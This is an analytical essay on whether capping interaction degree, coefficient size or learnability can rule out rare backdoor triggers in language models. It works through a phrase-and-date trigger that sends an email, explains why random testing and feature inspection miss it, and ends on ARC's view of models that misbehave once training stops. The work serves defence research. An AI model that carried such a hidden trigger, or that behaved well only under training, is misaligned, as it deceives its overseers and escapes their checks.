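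Two teams that use different dictionaries for the same model could therefore obtain different interaction orders for the same behaviour.

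## Should a restriction bound degree over tokens, embeddings or internal features?

To limit which texts can trigger a behaviour, a degree cap has to limit how many tokens the model combines. A cap over embedding coordinates does this indirectly. A cap over internal features does so only if a second cap limits how many tokens each feature depends on. But a cap low enough to exclude short trigger phrases also excludes much of what language models usefully do.

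We can judge a restriction by whether it excludes rare triggers, whether it admits useful functions, whether an outsider can check it, and whether a developer can meet it just by choosing convenient features.

### A phrase and a date

Suppose a model reads documents of 10,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 65,536, and sends an email only if a document contains both a particular three-token phrase and a particular four-token date. The phrase and the date don't overlap. If the phrase appears in one ordinary document in a million and the date, independently, in one in 10,000, the model sends the email for one document in ten billion. A tester who draws documents at random needs about 46 billion of them for a 99% chance of seeing the model send an email, which takes about a year and a half at 1,000 documents a second.

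### A cap over tokens

If the phrase and the date have fixed positions in the document, the detector is a product of seven single-token tests, so its interaction order is 7. If they can appear anywhere, the model can count the pairs of one phrase and one date. That count is a sum of functions that each depend on seven tokens, so its order is also 7, and a cap at 6 excludes both versions.

A cap of 6 still allows the model to respond to the phrase alone or the date alone. To exclude every three-token phrase, the cap has to be 2. Kang and colleagues' measurements suggest that this would exclude much of Llama's behavior. On short DROP passages, terms on one or two words predicted only 53% of the variation in its output, and a model with a cap of 2 couldn't reproduce the rest.

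A strict cap on order also excludes simple yes-or-no functions, such as a word search. The number of times the word "refund" appears in a document has order 1, but the function that outputs 1 if the word appears at all has order 10,000. This function equals 1 minus a product with one factor for each position, and expanding the product gives a term that involves every position. A designer could allow the model to apply a threshold to a low-order score, but then even a cap at 1 allows the trigger if the phrase and date have fixed positions. The model can count matching tokens and apply the threshold to the count, as a perceptron can for the 30-bit trigger.

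A token cap is attractive because an outsider can check it without understanding the model. If a model adds up the outputs of separate modules, each of which takes at most six tokens as input, its degree is at most 6 whatever the modules compute. A standard transformer doesn't have this structure, because its attention heads divide by a sum over many positions.

A developer can get around the cap only by changing the vocabulary. If the phrase and the date are each a single token, the detector has order 2. An inspector can look for such entries, since the vocabulary is a list of 65,536 strings.

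### A cap over embedding coordinates

A product of k embedding coordinates involves at most k tokens, so capping the degree over embeddings at k also caps the interaction order at k, whichever embeddings the developer chooses. Conversely, any function of interaction order k has degree at most 2k over generic 512-dimensional embeddings, because every function of a single token has degree at most 2 over them.

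For the phrase and date, a cap at 6 excludes the score under every embedding, and a cap at 14 allows it under generic ones. Between those values, whether the cap allows the score depends on the embedding. A developer can lower the degree to 7 by reserving one coordinate for each of the seven tokens, but no embedding can lower it further. This minimum holds only if each embedding depends on a single token, because an embedding of a whole sentence could already contain the result of the search.

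This cap is the easiest to build into a network. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026), a paper on comparing networks through their weights, describes transformers that combine bilinear feedforward layers with bilinear attention. The attention has degree 5 because it multiplies two attention scores, each of degree 2, by a value of degree 1. If both scores compare the same two positions, each term still involves only two tokens.

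The limits grow quickly with depth. One block, with attention followed by a bilinear layer, has degree at most 5 × 2 = 10 over the embeddings, and each term in its output combines at most three tokens, the one at its own position and two others. Three tokens are too few for the phrase and the date. In a second block, a term can include the first block's result at its own position four times and the results at two other positions three times each, so it can involve up to 9 + 7 + 7 = 23 tokens, and the degree limit rises to 100. Two blocks could therefore be enough for the detector, and useful language models have dozens of blocks.

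Using bilinear layers doesn't seem to reduce performance much. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) cites earlier results in which bilinear layers outperform ReLU layers in language modelling and perform only slightly worse than SwiGLU layers, which are common in current models. Those results concern deep models, so they don't show that a model with a low overall degree would be useful.

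### A cap over internal features

Suppose earlier layers compute a feature p, which is 1 if the phrase appears, and a feature q, which is 1 if the date appears. A head that multiplies p and q has degree 2 in these features. If the earlier layers also compute pq, the head can read it directly and has degree 1. Any degree cap of 1 or more then allows the behaviour.

The best argument for this restriction is that it would make inspection easier, since the term pq would stand out in a short list of terms that can cause the email. But the verifier has to know what p and q mean, and the restriction doesn't help with that.

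Checking that the inputs to each step look ordinary is also not enough. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a formula made of AND and OR gates that differs from a much simpler formula on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate receives each possible input pattern at least one time in eight, so an inspector who looks only for gates with rare input patterns finds nothing. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is true on only one input in 2^(n-1), where n is the number of input bits. The result of the check therefore depends on how the developer wrote the formula.

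### Caps on the features and the head together

If features have interaction order at most m over tokens and the head has degree at most k, the composition bound limits the model to order k × m. The phrase-and-date score is the product of a phrase count of order 3 and a date count of order 4, and has order 7. With m = 3 and k = 2, the limit is 6, which excludes the score. With m = 4 and k = 2, the limit is 8 and the score is allowed.

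These caps guarantee the same thing as a single cap over tokens, so they rule out just as many useful functions. Unlike the single cap, they make it possible to check a model in parts, first the features and then the head. They also stop a developer from hiding the whole detector in one feature, since that feature would need order 7.

A restriction could instead cap the realization degree, which adds the degrees rather than multiplying them, although Zhang and colleagues didn't propose it as a safety rule. Over tokens, with the phrase and date in fixed places, the detector has a realization degree of 7 when computed directly, 8 as its own feature, and 9 with separate features for the phrase and the date. So a developer can't lower this number by choosing features. But a useful model with a million features already has a realization degree of at least a million, so a cap that allows the model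 can't exclude a detector that adds 9.

The table compares the four restrictions. The row for the phrase and date gives the degree of the score that counts pairs.

| | Tokens | Embedding coordinates | Internal features | Features and head together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes rare triggers | Those that combine more tokens than the cap | At least those that the same cap over tokens excludes | No | Those that combine more than k × m tokens |
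| Admits useful functions | Few at a cap of 2 | No more than the same cap over tokens | Nearly all | Few if k × m is small |
| An outsider can check it | Yes, if the wiring limits what each part reads | Yes, in a network of polynomial layers | Only the head | Yes, if each feature reads few tokens |
| Convenient features can meet it | Only through the vocabulary | Only by simplifying functions of one token | Always | Only through the vocabulary |
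| Phrase and date | 7 | 7 to 14 | 1 or 2 | 7 |
| Basis | Implied by the lemma on low-degree functions | Polynomial layers exist, but for other purposes | Minsky and Papert argue against leaving features unrestricted | Implied by the composition bound |

Published arguments for any of these caps as a defence against triggers in language models are hard to find. The case for capping degree over tokens, or for capping the features and head together, is mostly inferred from theorems proved for other purposes.

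### Architectures designed for verification

Several recent proposals restrict a model's architecture so that people can verify or understand it, but they restrict something other than the total degree.

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, study networks that replace multiplications with Boolean logic gates, and report strong predictive performance on five benchmark datasets. To verify fairness and global robustness, they translate questions about a network into a SAT problem, which asks whether any setting of a list of yes-or-no variables satisfies a set of logical conditions. Global robustness concerns the effect of small changes at every possible input instead of at a few test inputs.

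Logic gates usually read two bits each, so every gate has degree at most 2, but the degree of the network can double at each layer. Kresse and colleagues' method doesn't need a low total degree, because a SAT solver that finishes has covered every input, however rare. In the phrase-and-date example, a verifier could check whether any document makes the model send the email. But the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and a document of 10,000 tokens has 160,000 bits.

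The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) contrasts bilinear layers, which researchers can analyse from the weights alone, with TensorLens, which rewrites an entire transformer as one linear operator. That operator depends on the input, so it describes how the model handles a particular text but does not bound the model's degree. The survey ranks interpretability among the least developed uses of tensor methods.

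Weight-sparse transformers restrict the features and the head at once by forcing most of the network's weights to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) measured how small a part of the network is enough to perform each of several simple tasks. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than in dense models that predicted text about equally well. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could make sense of a substantial share of the nonzero weights one at a time, which wasn't true of dense models.

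Sparsity limits how many units each unit takes input from directly, but the number it can depend on indirectly also grows with depth. If every unit takes input from four units in the previous layer, it can depend on up to 4,096 units six layers back. A circuit extracted for a known task shows how the model performs that task, but it doesn't rule out a second circuit that responds to the phrase and the date, because nothing in the task would activate the second circuit. A verifier would have to account for all the remaining weights, which is at least more realistic when most of them are zero.

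*Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) proposes restricting the later layers of a language model to attention within blocks, with a reported 4.0% loss in performance. It argues that analysts could then prove that certain information flows are impossible for any input. The restriction limits where the later layers can attend, but not how many tokens the model combines, since earlier layers could detect the phrase and the date and pass on the result.

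The most complete guarantees come from small systems with an exact specification. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes aircraft collision avoidance software that checks a lookup table first and runs a neural network only if the current situation falls outside the regions stored in the table. The paper varies the network's depth, width, activation function and output encoding to find the smallest combined system that meets the European aviation regulator's requirements by construction. No comparable table of correct answers exists for documents of 10,000 tokens.

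*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists building systems from smaller verified components as a research priority, and adds that guarantees may cover only some of a system's modules. This resembles capping the degree of the features and head together, but the paper does not specify what to verify about each component.

### Heavy coefficients

All the caps so far depend on what counts as a variable, but a restriction on the size of the Fourier coefficients depends on it less. XOR recodings, such as the switch to running products, move coefficients between sets without changing their sizes, so a heavy function stays heavy.

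Arbitrary reversible recodings can change the sizes of coefficients, but this isn't a problem for triggers. If a detector outputs 1 on a fraction δ of inputs and 0 elsewhere, the averaging rule keeps all its coefficients at or below δ in size, and a reversible recoding of uniform bits doesn't change δ. With the phrase and date in fixed places, the detector depends on 112 bits and δ is about 2 × 10^-34, so no such recoding can make it heavy.

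Useful functions, however, can lose their heavy coefficients when the variables are recoded. The parity of 30 bits has a single nonzero coefficient, equal to 1. A randomly chosen reversible recoding turns it into a function whose coefficients are typically about 1/33,000 in size, so the restriction now excludes a function it used to admit. A bad choice of variables can therefore make a requirement of heavy coefficients too strict, but it can't make the requirement admit a rare trigger. This changes if the developer can add features, because the trigger's detector has a coefficient of 1 on a feature that stores the detector's own result.

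*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* argues for heaviness as a condition on the correct labels. Using it to restrict models goes beyond that argument. The paper leaves to future work whether a defender could do better by assuming a particular model architecture.

### Learnability of the whole class

A criterion that doesn't depend on the variables at all is how hard it is to learn an unknown function from the class of functions that the restriction allows. Christiano and colleagues connect this to triggers through a game between an attacker and a defender:

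1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution gives the trigger input.
3. The attacker chooses another function from the class, f*, which disagrees with f on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a new random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to decide which.

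The defender has a full description of the function and can use it to label as many random inputs as needed. The defender has to judge one input as it arrives, which is easier than deciding whether a model contains a trigger.

The result depends on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label yes or no in every possible combination. The class of detectors that each accept exactly one input has VC dimension 1, because no detector accepts two inputs. The class of all functions of degree at most 3 on 100 bits, thresholded at zero, has VC dimension 166,751, the same as the number of coefficients.

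A reversible recoding renames the inputs without changing which combinations of labels are possible, so it leaves a class's VC dimension unchanged. Capping degree at 1 over 30 bits allows different functions from capping it at 1 over their running products, but both classes have VC dimension 31 when their outputs are thresholded. If the developer can also choose the features, the class includes every function that some choice of features allows, and its VC dimension grows accordingly. VC dimension therefore reflects the freedom to choose features, which a cap on degree over features doesn't measure.

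Christiano and colleagues prove that with unlimited computing power, the best defender fails with probability proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to 50%, the failure rate of random guessing. So the defender almost always wins if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

Their defence trains new models on random inputs labelled by the suspect model. Each sample has about 1/(5ε) inputs, few enough that there is at least an 80% chance that f and f* agree on all of them. A model trained on such a sample predicts f's output on the input being checked. The defender repeats this with many samples and rejects the input if most of the new models disagree with the suspect model on it.

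In the phrase-and-date example, suppose the attacker receives a random document and picks a phrase and a date from it. If ε is one in ten billion, each sample has about two billion documents. The constants in the proof give a failure probability of at most about 15 times the VC dimension times ε, so for a class with VC dimension 100 million, the defender's chance of success is at least about 85%. The defender needs about a thousand samples, or two trillion documents, compared with 46 billion for random testing, but doesn't need a trusted model or a rule about which behaviour is wrong.

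For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post by the Alignment Research Center, the group behind the paper. With 8 billion parameters, the bound gives no guarantee for this trigger. If the trigger occurred in only one document in ten trillion, the bound would guarantee about 99%. Rarer triggers are easier for this defence but harder for random testing.

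The defence in the proof takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues also show that every efficiently learnable class has an efficient defence. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, find a good approximation to any function in the class from random examples, whatever the input distribution. This covers functions over bits with a fixed degree cap, because a learner can fit their coefficients by linear programming. It also covers parity functions of any degree. The paper doesn't discuss degree caps or propose limiting AI systems to learnable classes, so both uses of the result are only implied.

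A class of functions can be easy to defend even when it is hard to learn. No efficient method can learn a large collection of random functions, but any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close to f.

Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree checks one bit at a time, and each bit's value determines which bit it checks next, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. For uniformly random bits, the defender only has to count the bits the tree checks on the given input and reject the input if there are too many.

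If a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the limit is 20 checks, a random input reaches a leaf beyond the limit with probability below 0.05%. If f and f* each check at most 20 bits on the trigger, they also disagree on every input that matches the trigger on those bits. There are at most 40 such bits, so f and f* disagree on at least a fraction 2^-40 of inputs. If ε is smaller than that, at least one of the trees must exceed the limit on the trigger. The attacker had to choose f before seeing the trigger, so f is very unlikely to be the tree that exceeds it.

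A degree cap of 20 would exclude many trees with longer paths. The defence accepts those trees and rejects only the inputs that take a long path. Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it uses the way a model computes its answer, as this one does. They hope to find other mechanistic defences, and they ask whether an efficient defence exists for circuits of logarithmic depth, which are hard to learn under a standard cryptographic assumption.

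The main weakness of the game is that the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger, even the class with VC dimension 1 would be indefensible. The attacker could use a detector for the trigger as f and a detector for some other random input as f*, and the defender could do no better than guess. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attacker who chooses a phrase and a date in advance and later writes a document that contains them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* makes the opposite assumptions, letting the attacker choose the input but giving it no control over the input distribution or the correct labels.

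ARC is most interested in models that learn a trigger through ordinary training, by behaving well only while there are signs that training is continuing. It argues that such triggers must be rare, since training would correct frequent misbehaviour, so they fall in the range where the theorem guarantees a defence. But it doubts that this defence would work, because the trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning instead of a random draw, and new models trained in a similar way might learn the same behaviour. ARC suggests giving the defender a record of the training process, which the game leaves out.
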